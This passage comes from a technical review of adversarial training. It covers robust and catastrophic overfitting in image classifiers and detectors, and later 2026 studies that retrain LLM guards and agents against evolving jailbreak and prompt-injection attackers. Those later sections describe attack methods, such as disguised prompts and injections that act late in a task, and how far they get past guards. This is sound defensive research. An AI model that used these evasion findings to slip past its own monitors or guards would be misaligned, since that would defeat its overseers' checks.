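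Lee and Chung then shuffled the labels of these hard images and trained a new network. It reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the shuffled images, which it could only have done by memorising them, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it did with the correct labels. Shuffling the same number of labels among the easy images severely damaged test performance. They also replaced up to 20% of the easy images with hard ones, and the decline became worse as the share of hard images grew. These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the suspected cause directly.

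As robustness declined, the network mostly lost its margin for error. Between the peak and the end of training, 10.2% of test images went from correct to incorrect under attack, and only 3.3% went from incorrect to correct. The final network still classified more than 95% of the images that became incorrect correctly when they were not attacked.

Another test comes from adversarial distillation, in which a "student" network is trained on attacked inputs to match the probabilities given by a robust "teacher" instead of the labels. Lee and Chung compared two teachers across five versions of the method, measuring robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The teacher with 66.1% robust accuracy produced students that averaged 40.7%, while a weaker teacher with 57.7% produced students that averaged 50.6%. The students' accuracy under PGD fell 7.2 points from its peak with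 the stronger teacher and 0.5 points with the weaker one.

On the hard images, the stronger teacher gave nearly certain answers, which pushed its students to fit images they could only memorise, while the weaker teacher spread its probability over several classes. In Lee and Chung's two-class theory, a teacher that assigns equal probabilities to both classes for a hard image does not keep pushing the student to fit it, because the loss is already lowest when the student assigns equal probabilities too.

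More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, give a more general reason to expect a gap between training and test performance. Suppose a model's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the input. Let $\hat R$ be its squared error on ordinary training data, and let $\sigma^2$ be the part of the error that no model can avoid on new data because the labels are noisy. Then

$$\text{robust test error} - \text{robust training error} \;\ge\; \sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{\hat R} + L\varepsilon\big)^2.$$

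An attack can shift the output by at most $L\varepsilon$, which limits the robust error on the training data, while the test error cannot fall below $\sigma^2$. If $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, $\hat R = 0.01$ and $L\varepsilon = 0.1$, the robust training error is at most $(\sqrt{0.01} + 0.1)^2 = 0.04$, so the gap is at least $0.25 - 0.04 = 0.21$. A smooth model that fits noisy labels too closely must therefore have a robust gap. But the same argument gives a gap on ordinary inputs, so it cannot explain why robust accuracy often declines while ordinary accuracy does not.

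If memorisation causes the decline, more data should also help. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by another classifier, average robust test error stayed fairly flat instead of climbing, although the error swung by almost ten points between epochs.

Several studies cited by Lee and Chung link robust overfitting to a sharp loss landscape, in which a small change to the weights or the input raises the loss a lot. Averaging the weights over training, which tends to find flatter regions, partly relieves the problem. These findings are compatible with memorisation, since a network that relies on the noise in individual images could well have a sharp landscape as a result. Finding sharpness therefore doesn't establish whether the sharpness or the memorisation came first.

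### Features shared between classes

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose that the network discards useful features. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so a wheel helps to tell a car from a frog but also raises the score for "truck". Early in training, the benefit outweighs the harm. Once the robust training loss is low, the extra score for "truck" accounts for more of the remaining loss, and the network can reduce that loss by relying less on wheels. It then has fewer features left for recognizing a car when an attacker disturbs the ones unique to cars.

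To measure this, Wei and colleagues calculated how much each internal feature contributes to the score of the correct class on attacked images. They compared these contributions between every pair of classes and added up the positive similarities. A higher total means the network relies more on features shared between classes.

| Point in training | Shared-feature total | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
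| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 36.9% |
| Peak | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| End | 9.0 | 42.5% |

The total rose and fell with robust accuracy, as the theory requires. Similar drops occurred on other datasets and with another type of network. But the total alone is not a reliable guide to robustness, since the final network was more robust than the network at epoch 10 even though it relied on shared features much less.

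Wei and colleagues also trained with a one-step attack until robust accuracy suddenly fell to nearly zero, and the total fell to 2.1. They conclude that forgetting shared features also underlies sudden collapse. The measurement fits this conclusion, but a network that lost its robustness for another reason might also stop using shared features on attacked images.

Both theories predict that distillation should help, so evidence that it does can't distinguish between them. A teacher's softer probabilities can preserve shared features, and they can also spare the student from memorising hard images. Two-class problems are a better test, because a feature common to both classes can't help to distinguish them from a third. In Lee and Chung's two-class simulation, robust test accuracy still collapsed as they added unlearnable examples, while robust training accuracy reached 100%. Robust overfitting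 can therefore happen without the loss of shared features, at least in simulated data.

### Weak attacks and the wrong objective

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Overfitting or Underfitting?*, argue that robustness declines because the attack used in training becomes less effective. Training rewards any change in the weights that lowers the loss, including changes that merely weaken the attack, so the network could end up training against weak attacks. They found that the gap in strength between the five-step PGD used in training and a 20-step version kept widening. Robust accuracy also fell less when the training attack used more steps. With PGD-10, it fell from 47.43% at epoch 30 to 31.71% at epoch 200, while with FGSM it fell from 44.36% to zero in a single epoch. When they let the attack improve along with the network, most of the decline disappeared.

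A weakening attack explains the FGSM result better than it explains the slow decline. In Rice and colleagues' experiment, the PGD-10 attack failed more and more often on training images while succeeding more and more often on test images. An attack that had become too weak would have failed on both. Rice and colleagues use this difference to distinguish the two problems, because a stronger attack on the training images exposes a sudden collapse, but robust overfitting shows up only on new images. They also found a slow decline with FGSM after reducing its step size to prevent a sudden collapse. Li and colleagues' improved attack also disturbed the network's inner layers, which may have made memorisation harder.

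*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) attributes the problem to the min-max objective. The defender lowers the loss because it is a smooth stand-in for the number of mistakes. The attacker raises the same loss, but a higher loss doesn't always mean a mistake.

Suppose there are three classes. One attack brings the scores of both wrong classes to 0.1 below the correct class's score. Another brings one wrong class's score to 0.1 above the correct class's and leaves the other wrong class's score 3 points below it. The usual loss is $\log\big(1 + \sum_j e^{d_j}\big)$, where $d_j$ is wrong class $j$'s score minus the correct class's score. The loss is 1.03 for the first attack and 0.77 for the second, so an attacker who maximises it picks the first, although only the second fools the network.

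The paper's alternative, BETA, looks for the input change that gives each wrong class its largest lead over the correct class, and then uses the most successful of these changes. Training still minimises the usual loss. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with PGD showed the familiar peak and decline, but those trained with BETA did not. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that develops the same idea, reports that BETA networks performed about as well at the end of training as at their best. The PGD networks were about as good at their peak, so BETA's advantage was that it avoided the decline.

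That result is hard to explain by memorisation alone, because BETA trains on the same fixed photographs. But the flawed objective can't be the full explanation either. With two classes, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{d})$, where $d$ is the wrong class's lead, so maximising the loss also maximises the lead, and BETA and PGD have equivalent objectives. The two-class theories of Li and Li and of Lee and Chung still produce robust overfitting, even though their attacker always finds the best of the changes it is allowed to make.

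Of these explanations, memorisation of hard examples has the best experimental support overall. It is the only one that researchers have both tested by intervention on real images and derived for two classes. It is still unclear how BETA avoids the decline.

### Why stronger attacks make it worse

A stronger attack leaves the network less signal to learn from. In Li and Li's model, an attack of size $\varepsilon$ reduces a signal of strength $\alpha$ to $\alpha - \varepsilon$, and their simulated network cubes this value. An attack that removes 90% of the signal therefore leaves a thousandth of its effect on the output, while the noise in each example remains as easy to memorise as before.

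Lee and Chung's counts fit this explanation. The number of training images that all 60 networks got wrong rose from 38 at a limit of 2/255 to 642 at 4/255, 5,217 at 8/255 and 7,865 at 10/255. The choice of teacher also mattered more as the attack grew. Students of four teachers ended with robust accuracies between 79.5% and 81.4% at 2/255, and between 41.9% and 55.5% at 8/255.

Overfitting increases with attack strength only up to a point. Wei and colleagues found little overfitting at 2/255 and more at each step up to 8/255, where robust accuracy fell 5.3 points from its peak. The drop was smaller at 12/255 (4.6 points) and at 16/255 (3.2 points). If overfitting depended only on the number of hard images, the drop would have kept growing. Wei and colleagues suggest that very strong attacks prevent the network from learning many shared features, so it has fewer to lose. Peak accuracy was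 also much lower under the strongest attack, at 31.3%, which left less room to fall.

### A detector trained on a few thousand attacks

These results come from image classifiers and simulations, so applying them to detectors is an extrapolation. Memorisation is the most relevant mechanism because most detectors have only two classes, and neither the shared-feature theory nor the objection to the attacker's objective applies in that case. Training a two-class detector for a long time on real data would therefore be a good test of the theories. If robust accuracy declined even with strong, regenerated attacks, memorisation would be the likely cause.

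For that to happen, the detector would need enough capacity to fit nearly all its training examples under attack. Li and Li's narrowest CIFAR-10 network reached only 64% robust training accuracy after 200 epochs, while one ten times as wide reached 99.6%. A few thousand examples are easier to memorise than 50,000 because the number of extra parameters needed grows with the number of examples.

The detector would also have to train for long enough to overfit. In the theoretical models, the time needed to memorise noise grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the time needed to learn the general signal stays the same. With a small training set, overfitting therefore begins sooner after the detector has learned the signal. Shire and Kim trained their prompt-injection filter for only three epochs, which may have been too short for it to overfit. A detector that passes over a few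 thousand attacks a hundred times is more likely to do so.

Finally, the attack would have to hide what makes at least some inputs harmful, so that the detector could fit them only by memorising irrelevant details. This is more plausible for a detector of altered images than for a malware scanner whose attackers can only append bytes, because appending bytes leaves the harmful code in the file. But a scanner that never learned to recognise that code would still have to memorise something else to fit those files.

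Stopping training when robustness to familiar attacks peaks would not necessarily protect a detector against new kinds of attack. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) tests a model that matches images with text and reports a gap in robust loss between the classes used in training and new ones. This gap is different from a decline over time, and it appeared at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.004 and after 50 to 200 epochs.

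## Why can robustness vanish within a single epoch?

Catastrophic overfitting can remove nearly all of a network's robustness within one epoch, whereas robust overfitting takes many epochs and usually leaves most of it in place. Catastrophic overfitting mainly affects developers who save computation by training against a one-step attack such as FGSM. During training, the loss surface becomes so curved that this attack stops working, and the network then trains on what are in effect ordinary inputs. Changes to the input that fool the network still exist, and a stronger attack such as PGD finds them almost every time.

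Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, define the collapse, which they call catastrophic overfitting, by comparing accuracy under the attack used in training with accuracy under a stronger attack used in testing. Accuracy under the training attack suddenly rises while accuracy under the stronger attack suddenly falls. Both changes appear on the training images as well as the test images, so the network has overfitted to the attack rather than to particular images. Accuracy on unattacked inputs gives no warning because it stays high during the collapse, according to *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compares training methods of this kind.

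### The discovery

Researchers already knew that one-step training often failed against stronger attacks. Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020), in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, retested a published one-step defence on handwritten digits. At the learning rate the defence's designers had tuned, the trained network classified 54.75% of images correctly under a 30-step attack. At a lower learning rate, its accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack rose from 96.37% to 98.03%, but fell to 1.23% under the 30-step attack.

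In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) traced many such failures to a sudden collapse they named catastrophic overfitting. They were trying to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, and found that FGSM could produce robust networks if each attack started from a random point near the image instead of the image itself. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8/255 per pixel and tested them with 50 steps of PGD.

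| Start of the training attack | Step size | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| A random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| A random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| A random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Wong and colleagues suspected that the failed runs had too little variety in their attacks. When FGSM starts from the image itself, it moves almost every pixel up or down by exactly 8/255, so the network never trains on smaller changes. A random start produces intermediate values, but a step of 16/255 removes them because it carries every pixel to the 8/255 limit or beyond, wherever the pixel started. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, PGD tended to find changes between zero and the limit, as this explanation predicts.

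A random start only raises the attack strength at which training collapses. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's experiments, ordinary FGSM training collapsed at perturbation limits above 5/255, and FGSM training with random starts collapsed above 8/255.

### How the attack stops working

FGSM computes the gradient at one point and then takes its whole step in a straight line. This works well if the loss keeps rising along that line, but if the loss rises and then falls, the step can overshoot the harmful region.

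An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Let $t$ be the fraction of the full FGSM step taken, and let $m(t)$ be the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score, so a negative value means a mistake. Suppose that early in training $m(t) = 1 - 1.2t$, and that after the collapse $m(t) = 1 - 6t + 6t^2$.

| Share of the full step | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
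| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 0.7 | −0.125 |
| 50% | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| 100% | −0.2 | 1.0 |

The training loss depends only on the last row, the full-length step. After the collapse, the attacked image scores as well there as the original, so training doesn't correct the errors that the network now makes at any step between about 21% and 79% of the full length. An attack that takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one will stop inside that range.

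*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of curve in a real network trained at 8/255. After the collapse, the network's accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply at a step size of 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli followed the process batch by batch. Their network had collapsed at epoch 13, so they restarted it from epoch 12 and trained it for four more epochs of 196 batches each:

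- Up to batch 140, the network was robust to PGD-10, and longer FGSM steps did more damage than shorter ones.
- Between batches 140 and 392, accuracy under PGD-10 fell to zero. FGSM steps of every length became about equally harmless, which suggests that the direction of the attack had become useless.
- After batch 392, the gradients grew quickly and the curve bent as in the example. Steps of 20% of the full length began to fool the network more often than full steps.

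In this run, the attack's direction failed before the bend was fully visible. This is a case of gradient masking, where the gradients no longer lead an attack to the harmful changes, although those changes still exist. The network can't easily recover because its training attack no longer produces examples that would correct it.

Catastrophic overfitting can be slower than its name suggests when training uses a different one-step attack. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained a network on one step of DeepFool, which adjusts its step length to each image. Robustness began to fall at about epoch 36 and reached zero at about epoch 65. Larger changes to an image remained more harmful than smaller ones, but the attack's own steps shrank until they were ineffective. With such a slow decline, a single curve of accuracy under PGD could look much like robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues' check,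 a strong attack on the training images, would distinguish the two.

### What happens inside the epoch

The most detailed measurements come from Pan (2026), *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. Pan trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 with ordinary FGSM at 8/255. The classifier's accuracy on validation images attacked with PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs, which used different random seeds.

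Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between the last copy saved before the collapse and the first saved after it, the network changed as follows.

| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The rise in ordinary accuracy makes sense if the network is no longer using capacity to resist attacks. Using copies of the network saved every 25 batches, Pan found that the steep part of the fall in robustness lasted about 75 batches.

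The collapse had a warning sign, but it was too brief to show up reliably in measurements taken once per epoch. Over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell, the cosine similarity between the weak and strong attack directions dropped from 0.79 to 0.32, so the angle between them widened from about 38 to 71 degrees while the network still resisted the strong attack. Teymourian and colleagues saw a shorter warning with a related measure, which compares the gradients at the start and end of the one-step attack. That measure began to fall at batch 3,775, and accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated at about batch 3,825.

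Even an attack with several steps can fail to reveal the collapse. Accuracy under PGD-3, which here took three steps of 2/255, rose to 86% while PGD-10 was defeating the network. Three steps were evidently too few to leave the region where the gradients are misleading. Someone who tested an FGSM-trained network with PGD-3 would have concluded that it had become much more robust.

The sharp drop in average robustness was the steepest part of a longer decline, in which images failed at different times. Pan tracked 1,000 validation images and found that 16% of those initially classified correctly under attack failed at least 100 batches before the median image. These early failures tended to have smaller margins between the correct class and the nearest wrong one. A second, independently trained network failed on images in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.48), so the order depends partly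 on the images themselves.

### What a "blind direction" is

Pan's explanation concerns the network's weights, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Training moves this point in directions that lower the training loss. A direction $v$ is blind if moving along it hardly changes the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ but greatly reduces robustness $R$. For a move of length $\lambda$ from weights $w$, Pan's definition amounts to

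$$|\mathcal{L}(w+\lambda v)-\mathcal{L}(w)| \le a\lambda, \qquad |R(w+\lambda v)-R(w)| \ge b\lambda,$$

where $b$ is much larger than $a$. The loss includes the training attack, so the direction is blind with respect to FGSM.

To test for such a direction, Pan needed two sets of weights. One was the network's current weights $w$. The other was their exponential moving average $\bar w$, which changes more slowly and stayed robust during the collapse, with 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10. Pan moved in a straight line from the average to the current weights,

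$$w(\lambda) = \bar w + \lambda\,(w-\bar w), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1,$$

and recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. Pan did this for 12 pairs of saved weights, six from before the collapse and six from after it. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path. On the six later paths, the network lost 69–77% of its robustness, with the sharpest change about 60–80% of the way along.

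Gradient descent corrects a change in the weights only if the change raises the loss. Along a blind direction, the loss is nearly flat, so training does little to bring the weights back. Pan describes them as wandering sideways off a plateau. The collapsed network's loss was no lower than that of the robust average, so training had not simply found a better optimum.

The measurements support the claim that training doesn't resist the collapse, but they are weaker evidence about what starts it. In arguing for a random drift, Pan assumes that the movement has no persistent bias. But Pan also reports that ordinary FGSM training, the method used for these measurements, does have such a bias, which eventually shifts the average too. A collapse at nearly the same epoch in three runs also looks more like the effect of a steady bias than of pure chance. Something about the attack or the loss could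 cause that bias.

The path may also be less flat than it appears. Pan's training procedure uses softened labels, which assign some probability to wrong classes. With ten classes and this much softening, even a perfect network has a loss of roughly 1.5. If the measured loss includes that floor, a 7.5% change in the total could be a much larger share of the part that training can still reduce. This would weaken the claim that the path is flat, but not the finding that the collapsed weights had no lower loss.

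### Explanations that blame the attack or the loss

Several groups have investigated whether the attack's lack of variety triggers the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues update Wong and colleagues' argument under the name "epsilon overfitting". They argue that because FGSM always takes a large step of the same size, the network can lower its loss in just the narrow regions where those steps land, without lowering it across the whole range of allowed changes. Varying the step size prevented the collapse in their experiments. This is good evidence that a fixed step size contributes, although varying it may have prevented the collapse without reversing the original cause.

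Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, blame the mismatch between FGSM's step and the gradient. FGSM moves every pixel equally, even if the gradient is large at only a few pixels. For a gradient $g$ with $d$ values, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the FGSM step is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\lVert g\rVert_1}{\lVert g\rVert_2\sqrt d}.$$

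Here $\lVert g\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\lVert g\rVert_2$ is the ordinary length. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the gradient were equally large at 30 of them and zero at the rest, the cosine would be $\sqrt{30/3072}$, or about 0.1, and the step would be nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Mehouachi and Jabari found that gradient concentration rose sharply as the collapse began. When they limited the total length of the change to the image instead of the change per pixel, training stayed stable.

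However, that comparison also changed the attack's strength. A change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, while the stable runs allowed only 32/255, or 0.13. Mehouachi and Jabari's results don't separate the effect of the limit's shape from that of the attack's size. Size clearly matters, since in their ImageNet comparison FGSM training gave 25.86% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 but 0.08% at 6/255, with almost the same accuracy on unattacked images.

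Robustness can also collapse when the training attack changes the wrong pixels. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) studies attacks that may change only a few pixels, but by a large amount. Networks trained with a one-step version ended with 0.0% accuracy under a strong set of sparse attacks, compared with 36.2% after training with 20 steps. Zhong and colleagues then tried smaller versions of the one-step changes on a collapsed network. Accuracy never fell below 69.1%, so the problem was the attack's choice of pixels, which a better step size would not have fixed.

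Zhong and colleagues also attribute the collapse to the training loss, which is jagged because the best pixels to attack can change abruptly after a small update to the weights. Smoothing the loss prevented the collapse. Accuracy on ordinary images fluctuated dramatically throughout training, whereas Pan's curves showed one sharp switch between two states. An explanation based on a flat path through the weights may therefore not apply to every kind of attack.

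A fourth explanation is that the network may learn to infer the correct label from the attack itself. FGSM uses that label to compute its change, so the change can carry information about it. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) calls this "self-fitting". Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare it to a backdoor, a hidden pattern a network has learned to associate with a particular answer. At a limit of 16/255, one of their collapsed networks had an accuracy of 76.62% under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD-10.

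To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues penalised attack patterns that resembled the average pattern for their class. With this penalty, the network did not collapse and finished with 33.99% accuracy under PGD-10. But the penalty may also have made the attacks more varied, so the result fits Teymourian and colleagues' explanation too. Another measurement by Zhao and colleagues fits the backdoor account less well. A shared trigger should make FGSM's changes to images of the same class more alike than PGD's, but they were less alike.

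Zhao and colleagues also differ from Pan on the role of weights. They found unusually large weights in collapsed networks and prevented the collapse by penalising them. Pan tried restoring only the groups of weights that had changed most, which raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 4.3% to 13.3%. This was still far below the healthy network's 40.9%, so the damage seems to be spread across the network. Both findings could be true if large weights help start the collapse but many other weights have changed by the time it is complete.

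The data also affect whether robustness collapses. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) triggered the collapse by adding features to image datasets that help with ordinary classification but can't provide robustness on their own. An explanation based only on the attack would have to account for why the same attack causes collapse on one dataset but not on another.

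A weak attack has the strongest support as a necessary condition for the collapse. *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that FGSM training on CIFAR-10 collapsed after 19 epochs, while training on attacks with more steps did not. Pan's account is compatible with this, because a direction that leaves the FGSM loss unchanged can still change the PGD loss. The PGD-10 loss would almost certainly have risen along Pan's paths as robustness fell. Measuring the loss along the same paths with FGSM steps of varied size would help connect the two accounts. If that loss also rose, varied attacks would supply the resistance to collapse that fixed-size FGSM lacks.

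### How this differs from a stored set

Unlike a stored set, FGSM training uses new changes for every batch, computed against the current weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\Big(\theta,\; x_i + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_i, y_i)\big),\; y_i\Big).$$

FGSM generates new examples throughout training, but always by the same procedure, with the same weakness. As with a stored set, the network can therefore lower its training loss without lowering its loss under the worst allowed change. Stored attacks become outdated because they stay the same while the network changes. FGSM's attacks change with the network, but the network learns parameters for which FGSM no longer finds strong attacks.

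The linear detector in the earlier worked example could not collapse in this way. Its score changes at a constant rate along any given direction, so one FGSM step finds the worst change within the limit. Catastrophic overfitting requires a nonlinear score, which any realistic neural network has.

A developer can't rule out a collapse just by regenerating the attacks. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) tracked the effect of regenerated one-step attacks on a small network for handwritten digits. The effect grew at first but then decayed rapidly, so the network no longer had useful adversarial examples to train on.

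### What carries over to detectors

All of these measurements come from image classifiers. None of the studies trained a malware scanner, a prompt-injection filter or a detector of adversarial images on a one-step attack and then tracked it under a stronger one. Metzen and colleagues trained their detector stably on regenerated attacks, but those attacks took several steps, so the result doesn't show that one-step training would be safe.

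The basic mechanism should carry over to any neural detector that trains on weak gradient attacks, because it doesn't depend on the number of classes. A detector might even have an easier shortcut, because developers often alter only the harmful training examples, since attackers have little reason to disguise harmless ones. Any trace of the attack method then predicts the label "harmful", and the detector could learn to recognise FGSM's traces instead of the harm. This is a conjecture, but a developer could test it by applying the same alterations to harmless inputs and checking whether the detector flags them.

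The shape of the collapse is harder to predict. Attacks on malware and text detectors often change only a few bytes or words, so they resemble Zhong and colleagues' sparse attacks more than small changes to every pixel. A detector trained on them might show erratic accuracy on ordinary inputs instead of a sudden drop. Detectors built from decision trees have no gradients for FGSM to use, so this form of gradient masking does not apply to them directly.

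Even a short training run can be long enough for robustness to collapse. Teymourian and colleagues, and Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, recorded collapses after roughly 2,500 to 3,800 batches. Shire and Kim trained their prompt-injection filter for longer than that, even in their short run. The filter was not at risk of this failure because it trained on stored prompts, but a filter trained for as long on one-step attacks could be.

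## Do detectors retrained in rounds collapse, level off or keep improving?

Five studies from 2026 retrained a defence for three to 20 rounds, and attack success generally fell or levelled off. None reports a detector that peaked and then collapsed against fresh attacks.

Four of the five studies trained detectors, so this evidence depends less on image classifiers than the evidence on overfitting does. The detectors screen prompts to a language model, an agent's proposed tool calls, web pages and Android apps. The fifth study trained an agent to ignore injected instructions and used no separate detector.

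### Stored attacks, fixed attackers and evolving attackers

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three sources of attacks for retraining a guard, a detector that labels each prompt sent to a language model as safe or unsafe. The first is a stored set of attacks. The second is a fixed attacker, which writes new attacks against the current detector in every round but never changes its methods. The third is an evolving attacker, which writes new attacks in every round and also adds new methods.

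The guard started from Qwen3Guard, an existing guard with eight billion parameters, and trained for 20 rounds. Each round continued from the weights of the previous one and used 500 prompts: 25 harmful and 225 harmless prompts in disguise, and the same prompts undisguised. The attacker made up to 20 attempts to disguise each prompt and stopped as soon as the guard misjudged one. If every attempt failed, it kept the last. The guard then minimised the average of

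$$L(\theta, \tilde{x}, y) + L(\theta, x, y),$$

where $x$ is the original prompt, $\tilde{x}$ is the disguised version and $y$ is the correct label for both. Because harmless prompts wear the same disguises as harmful ones, the guard can't lower this loss by treating a disguise as a sign of harm.

The attacker drew its disguises from a pool of strategies that grew from 50 to 200 during training. Qi and colleagues compared the full method with four variants with the same training budget and number of samples. They tested the trained guards on nine public collections of harmful prompts.

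| Attacks used in training | Harmful prompts caught, average |
|---|---|
| None (Qwen3Guard as released) | 84.7% |
| Stored set, made once with the final 200 strategies | 89.6% |
| New attacks from a fixed pool of 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| New attacks from a fixed pool of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| New attacks from a growing pool that ignores the guard's responses | 91.7% |
| New attacks from a growing pool that uses the guard's responses | 95.0% |

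Training on the stored set raised detection by 4.9 points over the released guard. With the same 200 strategies, writing new attacks against the current guard added another 2.9 points. The best result seems to come more from the guard's feedback than from the pool's growth, since the pool that grew without the guard's responses did slightly worse than the fixed pool of 200.

These differences are small, and Qi and colleagues list only one random seed, so a gap of a point or two could be chance. The stored set also came from the attacker's final pool, which included strategies discovered late in training, an advantage a real developer would lack. Most importantly, the nine test collections are fixed, so the table doesn't show how well the guard trained on stored attacks would do against an attacker who adapts to it.

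In a second, harder test, Qi and colleagues kept whole families of attacks out of training, choosing families that work differently from the training attacks, not just ones worded differently. They applied 30 strategies from these families to 100 harmful requests. The guard saved when the pool held 50 strategies let through 54% of the resulting attacks, and the guard saved at 200 strategies let through 26%. The final guard let through 38% when training left out the guard's feedback, and 49% when the pool was fixed at 50 strategies.

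Extra rounds on the fixed pool thus helped little, but they didn't make the guard worse. The evolving attacker ended with four times as many strategies, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of evolution. A fixed pool of 200 would have done so, but Qi and colleagues don't report one on this test. They also made these test attacks only once. When they let an attacker from the 150-strategy stage adapt to the 50-strategy guard, with up to 60 tries per request, it got through 84% of the time.

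### How quickly a fixed suite runs out

In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) give the clearest curves for a fixed and an evolving attacker. They first fine-tuned an agent built on a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples, then trained it with reinforcement learning. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the injected harmful task. A response earned 2 points for recognising and refusing the injection and lost 8 if the attack succeeded. It could earn up to 1.2 more for advancing the user's task, so refusing everything wasn't the best strategy.

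In each round, the attacker searched for injections that the current agent still followed. It favoured attacks that took effect late, measured by

$$\Lambda = t_{\text{dev}} - t_{\text{inj}},$$

the number of turns between the injection and the agent's first departure from its task. Yang and colleagues then froze one side at a time, on tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark.

| What changes between rounds | Attack success at the start | Attack success at the end |
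|---|---|---|
| Agent and attacker | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Agent only | 40.4% | 0.0% |
| Attacker only | 27.3% | 66.2% |

Against the frozen suite, attack success fell to 4.5% within three rounds. The agent could learn very little from the remaining six rounds because nearly every attack in the suite already failed. Against the evolving attacker, attack success fell more slowly and less smoothly over ten rounds.

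A falling attack success rate could mean that the agent is getting better at resisting attacks or that the evolving attacker is getting worse at finding them. The last row makes the second explanation less likely, because the same search more than doubled its success rate when the agent was frozen. The search may still have struggled against the later agents, which gave it fewer successes to build on. Without the search's preference for late-acting attacks, success against the frozen agent rose only to 51.0%.

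The frozen-suite curve measures success on the attacks used for training, so its plateau near zero doesn't mean that the agent resists other attacks. In a final test on AgentDojo, the agent trained on the static suite followed 9.7% of attacks and completed 76.2% of user tasks under attack, compared with 4.2% and 83.1% for the agent trained against the evolving attacker. The gap between 0.0% on the training suite and 9.7% in the final test is what one would expect from fitting the stored attacks. But the two tests evidently differ in other ways, since the curve starts at 40.4% and an undefended agent followed only 36.4% of attacks in the final test. Yang and colleagues ran the final test only on the finished agent, so it isn't clear whether the later rounds on the frozen suite helped, hurt or made no difference.

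Another of their experiments suggests that a guard can do well on a fixed suite and still miss variants of the same attacks. They rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand so that the harmful step looked like a natural part of the work and came several turns later. They kept the attacker's goal, the injection point and the targeted tool the same. Attack success rose from 14.6% to 33.3% against PIGuard, which screens the agent's inputs, and from 8.3% to 54.2% against TSGuard, which checks the agent's individual steps.

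The agent trained against the evolving attacker also did well when other researchers' attacks adapted to it. On AutoDojo, attacks succeeded against it 8.1% of the time, compared with 18.9% against Meta-SecAlign, the best of the three other defences in that test. Yang and colleagues didn't run the agent trained on the frozen suite there, so we can't credit the result to the evolving attacker alone. Their reward, initial fine-tuning and choice of training tasks could each have contributed.

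### Learning to detect or learning to block

Attack success can also fall because a guard blocks more readily. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to separate this effect from better detection. Its guard checks each tool call an agent proposes against a written policy, such as a limit on transfer size. The guard can pass a call, ask for verification or block it, but in the main test only a block stops the call.

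Shang and colleagues trained a guard based on Qwen3-14B for ten rounds with a fixed archive of 18 attack strategies. They trained another with an archive that grew to 25 strategies. Both runs generated new requests in every round, so the fixed run is closer to DARWIN's fixed attackers than to training on a stored set. An episode is one request and the tool calls it leads to. The test contained 535 episodes with a policy violation and 535 without. The next table shows the scores for the same predictions under both rules.

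| Guard | Violations missed, only "block" stops a call | Harmless episodes stopped | Violations missed, any flag stops a call | Harmless episodes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.63% | 3.55% | 3.18% | 14.58% |
| Fixed archive, ten rounds | 10.84% | 6.73% | 2.80% | 12.52% |
| Evolving archive, ten rounds | 8.22% | 7.48% | 2.99% | 12.52% |

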